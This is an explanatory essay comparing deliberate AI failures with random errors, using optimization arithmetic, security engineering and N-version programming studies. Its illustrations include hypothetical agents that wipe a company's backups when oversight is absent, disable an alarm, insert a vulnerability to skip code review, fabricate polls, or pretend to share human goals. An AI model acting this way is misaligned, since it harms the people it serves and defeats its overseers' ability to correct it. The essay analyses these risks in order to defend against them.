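# Are deliberate AI failures more dangerous than random errors?

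## What separates a deliberate AI failure from a random error?

AI safety researchers distinguish random errors from deliberate failures. A random error is a failure whose form does not depend on how much harm it does or on what the system would gain from it. In a deliberate failure, the system competently chooses an action because the action serves an aim that the people it works for would reject. "Deliberate" describes how the system chooses its actions and does not imply that the system is conscious.

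*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a mild example of an error in which AI systems missed the sarcasm in a suggestion to add glue to pizza so that the cheese sticks, and repeated it as serious advice. The paper also describes a hypothetical city-planning system that settles on a layout it rates as optimal, fabricates polls to show public support and hides complaints. A recurring argument in AI safety is that failures like the fabricated polls are far more dangerous than those like the glue advice.

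### Principals, proxies and optimizers

An AI system's principals are the people or organisation it should serve. They can rarely write down everything they want, so they train or instruct the system to maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system writes code and is rewarded according to how many of its proposed changes go live. The programmers want good code, but the proxy is the number of changes that go live, so the system is also rewarded when a change with a subtle fault gets past the reviewers.

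*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" in a strict sense, for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective represented inside the system. The paper contrasts this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in but runs no search. Its designer did the searching earlier, by going through possible tools until one worked. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network, for ones that do well on the task. The finished network may be more like the bottle cap, or it may run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. If it does, the objective of that search can differ from the one its developers used in training.

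A catastrophic state is an extremely harmful outcome that nobody can reverse. By contrast, in *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their principals want), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Developers can then observe bad behaviour and retrain the system on it before anything irreversible happens. If ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the value at stake, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, the damage it can do in the meantime is at most about ρk. The stakes are low when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If a single decision can bring about a catastrophic state, ρ alone is about as large as that total, so faster retraining does not help.

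Christiano does not think low stakes guarantee safety. Even if every big change happened slowly, the world could still deteriorate through many small steps if humans could not understand what the AI systems were doing at each one.

### Three ways to lose a company's data

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its data. An agent answers questions and also takes actions, such as running commands and deleting files. The company keeps three copies of the data on separate machines.

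In the first version of the story, the agent gets a file path wrong during a routine clean-up and deletes one copy, which the company restores from the remaining two. This is a random error because the slip had nothing to do with what the copy contained or whether others existed. A predictable error can still be random in this sense, so a bug that strikes every Tuesday counts as long as the harm played no part in selecting what went wrong. Random errors can also be serious. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance.

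Now suppose the company tells the agent to cut storage costs. The storage bill is the proxy. The agent compares ways of lowering it, notices that two of the copies contain nothing missing from the third, and deletes them. Nobody loses any data that day, but the next disk failure could destroy everything. This harm is a by-product of pursuing the proxy. The agent had no use for the harm, but it didn't pick those files at random either. Backups count as waste when the only measure is cost, so a search for savings leads to them.

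The last version is a deliberate failure. The agent has an aim that sets it against the company, and losing the data would serve that aim. It wipes all three copies on a day it chooses, perhaps when the one engineer who could interrupt the process is on a plane. Wiping a single copy would gain it nothing, since the company would restore the copy and take away the agent's access.

The cost-cutting agent and the hostile agent both delete files on purpose, so distinguishing them requires a more precise test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.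 He intended to get the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

In the storage example, the test compares deleting the copies with leaving them alone. If the bill were going to fall anyway, the cost-cutting agent would do just as well to leave the copies alone, so it intended the lower bill. It didn't intend the loss of the backups, because if a disk fault were going to destroy them anyway, the bill would still be high and the agent would still have a reason to delete them. The hostile agent did intend the loss, because if all the data were going to vanish anyway, it could leave the copies alone.

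Ward and colleagues also count the means to a goal as intended. A robot that resists attempts to switch it off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist. By-product harm can therefore become deliberate failure without any change in the final goal. Suppose an alarm would have stopped the cost-cutting agent from deleting the backups, and the agent disabled the alarm first. Its final goal was still only to cut costs, but it intended to disable the alarm, which the company would reject. Shah and colleagues describe a similar change in a code-writing system. Once the developers trust it with more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it release code without review, and from then on it is working against the people who check its code.

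None of this depends on whether the system has subjective experience. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) draws on the legal philosopher Duff's account of intent, which requires an agent to want an outcome, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that a system trained by reward could plausibly meet these conditions without planning, but concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Ward and colleagues' test avoids some of this difficulty because observers can apply a version of it to behaviour alone.

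A deliberate failure can also begin with an accident. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* points out that a flawed ordinary program tends to do something dumb or break, whereas a flawed AI system might be optimizing powerfully for something other than what its builders wanted. One commenter on the essay described this as a "random" failure that turns into adversarial optimization and so becomes hard to correct. Whether a failure counts as deliberate or random depends on how the system selects the harmful action, regardless of whether its aim came from a developer's honest mistake.

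### Benign and malign failures

Christiano made a similar distinction in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle an unfamiliar situation. It may simply behave erratically, or it may behave in a way that helps an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system continues to act competently but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. He argued that benign failures do not systematically work against human values, while malign failures favour whatever goals AI systems tend to end up with, at the expense of those values.

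A failure can be "malign" without any ill will, as a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. An agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will still navigate expertly, but to a red object instead of the door.

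Christiano's malign class therefore includes two of the three storage cases; only the mistyped path is benign. The hostile agent is clearly malign. The cost-cutting agent is malign too, because it competently pursues the lowest possible bill when the company wanted cheap storage for data that stayed safe.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind draw a similar boundary in different terms. They speak of "misalignment" when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and of "mistakes" when it did not know. They define knowing very broadly, to include any factor the system could in principle predict, even one that it could not put into words but that researchers could find in its internal activity. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, that is a mistake. By this standard, the cost-cutting agent is misaligned if it has the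 information that the extra copies are backups, and otherwise has made a mistake.

Christiano attached two caveats to his distinction. First, the line is not always clear. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like simple incompetence, but searching for the best way to satisfy it produces an adversarial optimizer, a system that can better achieve its aim by defeating its principals' intentions or safeguards. Second, benign failures in high-stakes situations can still pose an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, just as human incompetence can.

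The distinction is even harder to draw in real systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites an image classifier that learned to label tumours as malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture, which worked on its training data but failed on more varied images. The classifier could be described as competently pursuing the wrong goal (spotting rulers) or as lacking the skill to recognise cancer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as one of goals only if the system was capable of the intended task in the new setting but consistently did something else. By that standard, the classifier's failure looks to me like a lack of skill, since nothing suggests it could have recognised the cancer without the ruler.

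Deliberate failures and random errors need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why with a planner made of two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions reduce blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they also make the planner more competent at reaching the wrong goal. For example, a more capable storage agent would mistype fewer paths but would also find the "redundant" backups sooner.

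### Two meanings of "more dangerous"

A "more dangerous" failure can mean one that does more harm each time it happens, or one that does more expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by the probability of the failure. A failure that does more harm each time may not do more expected harm if it is rare enough.

Christiano, comparing failures of every size, thought malign ones less likely than benign ones. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind compared only severe harms, and expect those from mistakes to be significantly less likely than those from misalignment. The two views are compatible because they cover different ranges of severity, but neither is based on a measured rate.

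*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that competent pursuit of a wrong goal "might be more dangerous" than a failure of capability, because the agent can use its capabilities to "visit arbitrarily bad states".

The argument is that a random error rarely leads to a catastrophic state, because in most settings such states make up a very small share of the errors a system can make. An optimizer searches for catastrophic states if they would serve its aim, so their rarity protects its principals much less. A deliberate failure should therefore do far more harm than a random error when it happens, regardless of which is more common.

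## How does searching make a very rare outcome likely?

The protection that rarity gives against random errors is easy to calculate. Let the base rate, ε, be the probability that one action drawn without selection leads to a catastrophic state. One such action is safe with probability 1 − ε. If a system takes n of them, and each is independent of the rest, all n are safe with probability (1 − ε)^n. The probability that at least one leads to a catastrophic state is therefore:

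1 − (1 − ε)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is one in a billion (10^-9). If the system takes a thousand actions, the formula gives a probability of about one in a million, which is about a thousand times the probability for a single action. The result is close to n times ε as long as n times ε is far below 1.

Now suppose an optimizer compares many candidate actions but carries out only one. If it ranks catastrophic states above all others and can tell which candidates lead to them, it will carry out a catastrophic action whenever at least one candidate is catastrophic. The same formula gives the probability of this, but n is now the number of candidates compared instead of the number of actions taken. For a billion candidates, the probability is about 63%.

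In *The power of selection*, the blogger tsvibt (2022) derives that when a search keeps the best of n independent samples, the probability that at least one sample is as rare as one in n is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If one candidate in a billion is catastrophic, a set of a billion candidates contains one on average, but some sets contain two or three and others contain none, so the probability of at least one stays below 100%.

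| Independent draws (n) | Probability that at least one is catastrophic, if ε = 10^-9 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 5 billion | 99.3% |

By these figures, a system that takes a billion random actions is as likely to cause a catastrophe as an optimizer that compares a billion candidates and acts once. But the random system has to carry out all its actions in the world, where its principals can see and correct the smaller errors, while the optimizer's principals see only one action.

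The table also shows that a weak search adds little risk. An optimizer that compares only a thousand randomly drawn candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a catastrophic one. Searching therefore makes a catastrophe likely only if the optimizer compares an enormous number of candidates or has a better method than drawing them at random.

### The largest of many random numbers

*Optimization Amplifies* (Scott Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates the effect with numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Garrabrant puts the probability that one such number exceeds 4 at about 0.006%. Picking the largest of a great many such numbers almost always gives one above 4.

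His percentage is twice what it should be. About 0.006% of the numbers are more than 4 away from zero in either direction, but only half of those, about 0.003%, are above 4. That is roughly one in 32,000, which agrees with tsvibt's figure of about one in 30,000. The error doesn't affect the argument, because doubling the number of draws makes up for it. With 100,000 draws, the largest exceeds 4 about 96% of the time. With a million, the chance that none exceeds 4 is about 2 in 100 trillion.

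This kind of search finds rare things much more easily than large ones. tsvibt calculates that the best of a thousand draws lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million about 4.7, so searching a thousand times as much gets only about one and a half times as far above the mean. If harm grew this slowly, a stronger search for harm would be only somewhat worse than a weaker one. The argument therefore depends on cases where harm jumps. For example, the company with three copies of its data is barely harmed by losing one or two of them, but it loses the data entirely if the third goes too.

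Garrabrant's other example shows that strong selection also magnifies small differences in the target. In it, someone draws random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from .499. With ten numbers, the pick tends to land near 0 or 1, with almost even odds. With a great many, it almost certainly lands next to 1, because 1 is .501 away from .499 and 0 is only .499 away. If the target is instead the number furthest from .501, then with as many numbers the pick almost certainly lands next to 0.

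Any number above .998 is further from .499 than 0 is, so it is picked over any number in the lower half. Each draw has a 0.2% chance of landing there. By the formula for rare outcomes, ten draws include such a number about 2% of the time, so the pick comes from the upper half about 51% of the time. With a thousand draws, the chance of a pick from the upper half rises to 93%, and with ten thousand, the chance of a pick from the lower half is about one in a billion. A developer who typed .499 instead of .501 would see no problem in a test with ten draws but would get the opposite of the intended result with ten thousand.

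### Measuring a search in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed measuring the strength of a search in bits of optimization. The calculation starts with the fraction of all possible outcomes that serve the aim at least as well as the one the search reached. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over this fraction.

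For example, LessWrong's *Optimization* gives 19.9 bits for a solution so good that only one random try in a million would match it. One in a billion comes to 29.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are good enough, so an outcome a thousand times rarer needs only about ten more bits.

The number of bits depends on what would have happened without the search. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews Yudkowsky's measure along with several others, compares the results of a search with a default distribution, such as the outcomes to expect if the system did nothing. The base rate ε similarly depends on how the unselected actions arise, so "one in a billion" means little until that is specified. An agent that typed random characters would almost never produce a working command to delete a backup, while one that learned from engineers' command histories might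 produce one every day without any bad aim.

Rarity alone does not prove that anything was searching. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. A mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would have needed 30 bits of optimization to produce it, and Yudkowsky asks how an observer could rule out such a mind. He answers that assuming a mind with a certain aim must improve predictions by more than enough to justify the extra assumption. By this standard, the loss of three backups in one night is evidence of a deliberate failure if someone can name an aim that the loss serves and that also explains other things the agent did. A freak accident can be just as improbable without fitting any such aim.

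Several readers objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and the effort. A program that tests a billion options and a program that goes straight to the best one both score 30 bits. Yudkowsky replied to one reader that effort is a separate quantity, which his measure isn't meant to include. But effort matters a lot for judging danger, because it determines whether a real system could run the search.

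### Why guided search is cheaper

If an optimizer needed one second to evaluate each candidate, comparing a billion of them would take about 32 years. But it can avoid most of this work if it learns something from each step. Thirty yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining candidates can single out one among 2^30, or about 1.07 billion.

A lock with nine dials of ten digits each has a billion combinations. Somebody who tries them blindly needs half a billion attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a single dial is right, 90 attempts are enough, because the person can solve each dial separately.

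The mathematics in tsvibt's post shows a similar advantage for outcomes that are the sum of many parts. The best of ten whole samples is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A search could instead split each sample into ten equal, independent parts, pick the best of the ten versions of each part, and add them up. The total would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is further by a factor of the square root of ten. A blind search would need well over a million whole samples to do as well.

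Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, gave an example of this from computer security in a 2017 talk published by the Future of Life Institute. A program may contain a dozen flaws that cause little trouble in ordinary use, but an intelligent attacker might find all twelve and chain them together to break in. Suppose a random input has a one in a hundred chance of triggering each flaw. If the flaws are independent, the probability that it triggers all twelve is 10^-24. An attacker who can see the effect of each flaw separately can find them one at a time, in about 1,200 tries in total.

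Searching reduces the number of guesses this much only if partial success is visible. If the nine-dial lock gives no feedback until every digit is right, even a skilled thief has to guess. Good passwords and encryption keys rely on this, since a nearly correct one reveals nothing. An agent that wanted to destroy a company's data would usually have much more information. An inventory lists the machines that hold the copies, the permissions show which of them the agent can write to, and a calendar shows when the engineer is on a plane. Each fact rules out most of the possible command sequences, so the agent might need to compare only a handful of plans.

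### Does the search need an adversary?

Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. A program takes one-kilobyte inputs, so there are about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of these make it do something its designer never intended. Even if the program received a billion random inputs per second, it would not receive one of them before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might still find one.

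The attacker also cannot be finding bad inputs by sampling, because only about one input in 10^2,300 is bad and no computer could compare that many candidates. Finding one takes more than 7,600 bits of optimization, which the attacker gets by studying how the program works. The calculation with a billion blind comparisons therefore understates what an informed search can do.

The philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces a clever opponent. The security professional says this is almost right, but "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." She explains that anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a program into states its designer didn't imagine. Random inputs almost never do this, because nothing steers them toward those states.

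Garrabrant likewise notes that his point applies to any optimization, hostile or not. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay that defends Yudkowsky's view, cites an example from biology in which a researcher repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults, and the insects began eating eggs and larvae.

The same essay concedes that many people find talk of strange selection forces unconvincing, and it restates the argument in terms of assumptions. A designer assumes that a system cannot learn some harmful behavior. A more capable system is no more dangerous if the assumption is true, but it is more likely to find the harmful behavior if the assumption is false, so in that case the designer would rather have a less capable one.

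One commenter made two objections to this version. First, a false assumption can cause a disaster in a system that understands nothing, such as the controls of a nuclear reactor or an aircraft. Second, an intelligent system might notice that an assumption is false and do nothing about it. Both objections seem right, and they narrow Yudkowsky's claim without refuting it. A search makes a system more likely to find a hidden flaw, but the flaw becomes more dangerous only if the search favours outcomes that exploit it. It might favour them because of hostility or for other reasons.

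### The conditions the argument needs

Garrabrant's example of picking the largest number works because numbers above 4 exist and the program can read each number's exact value, can pick any of them, and aims to pick the largest. Likewise, the argument about AI holds only if a catastrophic state exists and the system can recognise it, can reach it, and has an aim that ranks it highly.

If no catastrophic state exists, ε is zero and the formula gives zero for every n. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security professional says that an attacker's intelligence makes no difference to a system that has no way to misbehave. A reader made a similar point about the puzzle that opens Garrabrant's essay. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5, but nobody knows whether any number above 2 also has this property in base 6. A rough probability argument implies that none does,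 and a check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. The reader commented that such a number either exists or doesn't, and that a superintelligence could not change that. In the storage example, if the company kept one copy on a disk in a vault, disconnected from any network, no sequence of commands could destroy all three copies. There is no such guarantee if a catastrophic state is merely rare, even if ε is far too small to distinguish from zero by random trials.

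Searching raises the probability of a catastrophe less when the system is worse at recognizing catastrophic candidates. If it cannot tell them from the rest at all, comparing a billion candidates makes no difference, and the probability that its one action is catastrophic falls back to ε. Suppose instead that it recognizes every catastrophic candidate but also mistakes one harmless candidate in a thousand for a catastrophic one. Among a billion candidates, it will find about one real catastrophe and a million false ones. It cannot tell which is real, so its chance of picking the real one is about one in a million. The search has gained 10 bits instead of 30, and comparing more candidates would not help, because real and false finds would increase in the same proportion. Three independent checks of this quality would raise the chance to a little under a half, but checks that make the same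 mistakes would raise it much less.

Noise in the system's judgement causes a related problem, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a calculation by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which a decision-maker picks the option with the highest of three noisy estimates. If the options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the chosen option is on average 0.85 worse than its estimate. A hostile system that roughly estimated the value of a billion plans and picked the highest-rated one would often pick a plan it had badly overrated.

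*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a general theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that quantifies the need for information. Roughly, if a controller that observes its environment can narrow down the environment's final state by some number of bits more than one that acts blind, it must have at least that many bits of information about the environment. A system can also gain information by trying things out, but these trials are real actions that its principals may notice.

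The system must also be able to carry out the plan it finds. If the agent that manages the company's backups has no permission to delete the third copy, it can't destroy the data even if it knows exactly which command would do so. Partial obstacles only lower the probability. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 35% of the time, which cuts the 63% from the earlier calculation to about 22%. This protection ends if the company later gives the agent wide enough permissions, even if the agent's aim and skill stay the same.

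The aim makes the largest difference. If it is unrelated to the catastrophic state, the winning candidate is no more likely to be catastrophic than a random one, so the probability stays at ε however long the search. If the aim ranks catastrophic states below everything else and the system can recognise them, searching makes them less likely than chance would. The system will then choose one only if all n candidates are catastrophic, which happens with probability ε^n. Comparing two candidates lowers the probability from one in a billion to one in a billion billion.

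An optimizer selects a catastrophic state only if no other candidate scores higher on its aim, so a fairly high score is not enough. But the aim doesn't have to mention the harm. The cost-cutting agent's aim, for example, was only to lower the bill.

As AI systems become more capable, they are likely to get better at recognising catastrophic states, and their principals may give them more access, so limits on recognition and reach are likely to weaken over time. Yudkowsky concludes in MIRI's dialogue that developers should prevent any search that would hurt them if it found something, rather than run it and count on it to find nothing.

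## How do defences against accidents differ from defences against opponents?

A defence that works well against accidents can be useless against attackers, and the reverse is also true. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) illustrates this with cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other. An opponent who controls the network can alter, hold back or repeat any message. The network then behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper calls this Satan's computer and contrasts it with Murphy's computer, named after the law that anything that can go wrong will.

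Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) contrasts reliable software, which has to work despite random faults, with secure software, which has to work despite an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Needham learned the difference from his own work. In 1978 he and a colleague published a protocol in which two users, Alice and Bob, prove who they are by returning each other's random numbers. Each number is encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it. Seventeen years later, Lowe pointed out that the protocol fails if Alice starts a session with a dishonest user, Charlie. Charlie forwards her opening message to Bob and passes Bob's encrypted reply back to her. Alice decrypts Bob's number, thinking it is Charlie's, and sends it to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is Alice. Anderson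 and Needham compare this to a weak player who takes on two grandmasters at postal chess and relays each one's moves to the other.

Transmission errors would not have exposed the flaw in those seventeen years, because every message in the attack is valid and only its destination is wrong. The simple repair was to include the users' names in the messages.

Opponents also profit from ordinary mistakes. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management, not from broken ciphers. One prepayment system for electricity protected the amount of money on each token but not the code for the price. Fraudsters could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Random misprints would rarely have produced such a low price, so without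 fraudsters the blunder would have cost the utility very little.

### Checksums and secret keys

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file and stores with it. When the computer reads the file later, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored number. A randomly scrambled file matches its old 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion times, because the checksum has 2^32 possible values.

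A forger doesn't face these odds, because the formula is public and anyone who alters the file can calculate the new checksum and store it in place of the old one. Even if the forger can't replace the old checksum, the most common kind uses such simple arithmetic that they can work out four extra bytes that give the altered file the same checksum as the original.

The usual remedy is a keyed code, which a computer calculates from the file and a secret key. Without the key, a forger can only guess, and each guess at a 32-bit code again has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding. Designers use longer codes because a forger can guess many times. As with a password, the forger can't tell whether a wrong guess was close.

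This protection depends on who holds the key. If the company's storage agent writes the backups, it probably needs the key to produce valid codes. A hostile agent could then write a useless backup with a valid code. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the key on a machine the agent cannot read, and that machine would have to check for itself that each backup could restore the data.

### Machines that crash and machines that lie

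Computers that hold copies of the same record have to agree on every change, even if some of them fail. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, tolerating f failed machines requires at least 2f + 1 machines in total when the failed ones simply stop, but 3f + 1 when they may send false messages.

A stopped machine looks the same as a slow one, so the group cannot wait for everyone. It has to decide once all but f machines have responded, where f is the number of crashes it must tolerate. With three machines and one possible crash, two responses are enough. Any two pairs share at least one machine, which has a record of the earlier decision and can prevent a contradictory one.

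If the shared machine is lying, however, it can vote yes in one pair and no in the other. Adding a fourth machine solves this, because each decision then takes three votes, and any two groups of three share at least two machines, at most one of which is lying. In general, two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f. To tolerate crashes, they must share at least 1 machine, so n must be at least 2f + 1. To tolerate lies, they must share at least f + 1 machines to guarantee that one is honest, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

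Without digital signatures, a system needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f machines that send false messages, even if messages always arrive by a known deadline. Signatures stop a machine from misreporting what another one sent, so with the same deadline the system needs fewer machines.

A machine can "lie" in this sense without any aim. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* describes a case from May 2008, when one of a Space Shuttle's four control computers disagreed with the other three while NASA was loading fuel for a mission. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed, and during troubleshooting the last two did as well. All four computers were working properly. The fault was a crack through a diode in a box that sent them messages. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened the start of each signal until it was neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1, so receivers with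 slightly different thresholds could read it differently.

Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a story about Byzantine generals who must coordinate an attack although some of them may be traitors. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, thinks it is nearly impossible to build a highly dependable system that does not tolerate such faults. The Shuttle case suggests that accidents, like opponents, can make machines give false information, so a system designed to survive only crashes could fail completely because of a cracked diode.

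When the faults come from an opponent, the value of f is harder to justify than the formula. A cracked diode does not crack the diodes in other boxes, but an attacker who takes over one machine through a software flaw can use the same flaw on every machine that runs the same software, so adding more of those machines doesn't help.

### Flipped bits

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that if each bit flips at random with a fixed probability below one half, there are codes that carry information at a positive rate (in proportion to the number of bits transmitted) with as few errors in the recovered message as the designer likes. If a quarter of the bits flip at random, a long enough code can carry about 19 bits of information for every 100 it transmits.

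The limit is lower if an opponent chooses which bits to flip. A binary code with a positive rate can then guarantee that the receiver recovers the one correct message only if the opponent can flip less than a quarter of the bits.

Two codewords of 1,000 bits each illustrate the reason. If the designer picked them at random, they differ in about 500 places. Random noise that flips 250 bits hits about 125 of these places and about 125 of the others. The result differs from the true codeword in 250 places and from the wrong one in about 500, so the receiver can tell which one the sender meant. An opponent who knows both codewords makes all 250 flips in places where they differ. The result is then equally far from both, so the receiver can only guess.

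The designer can't solve this problem by spacing the codewords further apart, because that leaves too few of them. At most 2,000 strings of 1,000 bits can all differ from each other in at least half their positions, so choosing one of them conveys only about 11 bits.

The opponent and the noise flip the same number of bits, so the opponent's only advantage is knowing where flips do the most harm. The sender can remove this advantage by scrambling and masking the bits using a secret rule shared with the receiver, who can undo it. The opponent then doesn't know which positions matter, and his flips do no more harm than random ones.

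In all three cases, the defence against an opponent also works against accidents of the same size. A keyed code detects random corruption, four machines that tolerate one sending false messages also tolerate one crashing, and a code that corrects any 200 flips corrects 200 random ones. A defence designed only for accidents fails in each case against an attack of the same size. Anderson and Needham similarly suggest that learning to program a computer controlled by an opponent ("Satan's computer") may help engineers to program one that fails by accident ("Murphy's").

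### What three copies are worth

The company with three copies of its data relies on redundancy too. If each copy fails on a given day with probability 1 in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. If the company restores any lost copy by the next day, it would lose everything about once every 2.7 million years.

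A single event, such as a fire or a faulty update that reaches every machine, could also destroy all three copies. If such a common cause has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per day, the company loses everything about once in 274 years. The common cause is 10,000 times as likely as three independent failures, so it accounts for almost the entire risk. A fourth copy exposed to the same event would hardly reduce that risk.

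Such common causes are easy to overlook. Driscoll describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics in one "bullet-proof" enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and pieces of its plastic casing went through the other two and destroyed them. Bellovin (2010) recounts in *Risks of Computers* that during the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, the main alarm server failed and a backup took over, as intended. But the alarm program moved its data to the backup, which then crashed as well.

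A hostile agent that can delete all three copies is a common cause of failure, and it can also choose when to act. If the agent turns hostile with probability q, the company loses everything with probability of about q, whether it keeps three copies or thirty. Restricting the agent's access restores some of the protection, but less than the original calculation suggests, because the agent can wait for an accident to destroy the copies it cannot reach. If the agent notices a failure before the company restores the lost copy, and no common cause intervenes, the average waits for such an accident are as follows.

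| Copies the agent can delete | Average wait until all three can be lost on one day |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 million years |
| One | 2,700 years |
| Two | 2.7 years |
| Three | No wait |

The advantage of choosing when to attack is clearest for the agent with access to two copies. The third copy still fails on only one day in a thousand, but the agent needs only one such day, so it waits for one before attacking.

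Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to methods for making AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 10^-10 if they are independent, and with probability 0.1 if they always fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. One such condition is that a model learns early in development to pretend that it shares human goals. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often safeguards would fail together.

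### Programs that make the same mistakes

Accidents and attacks would differ most if random errors were independent. Software engineers once hoped to achieve this independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a majority would very rarely be wrong.

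Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

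Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes each programmer's own errors and leaves the shared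 ones.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small program and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. More testing could not easily settle the matter for the most critical systems. As Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need.

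Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

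Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on only 131. But much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved on them much less. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but many failed nearly that often, because voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three versions share.

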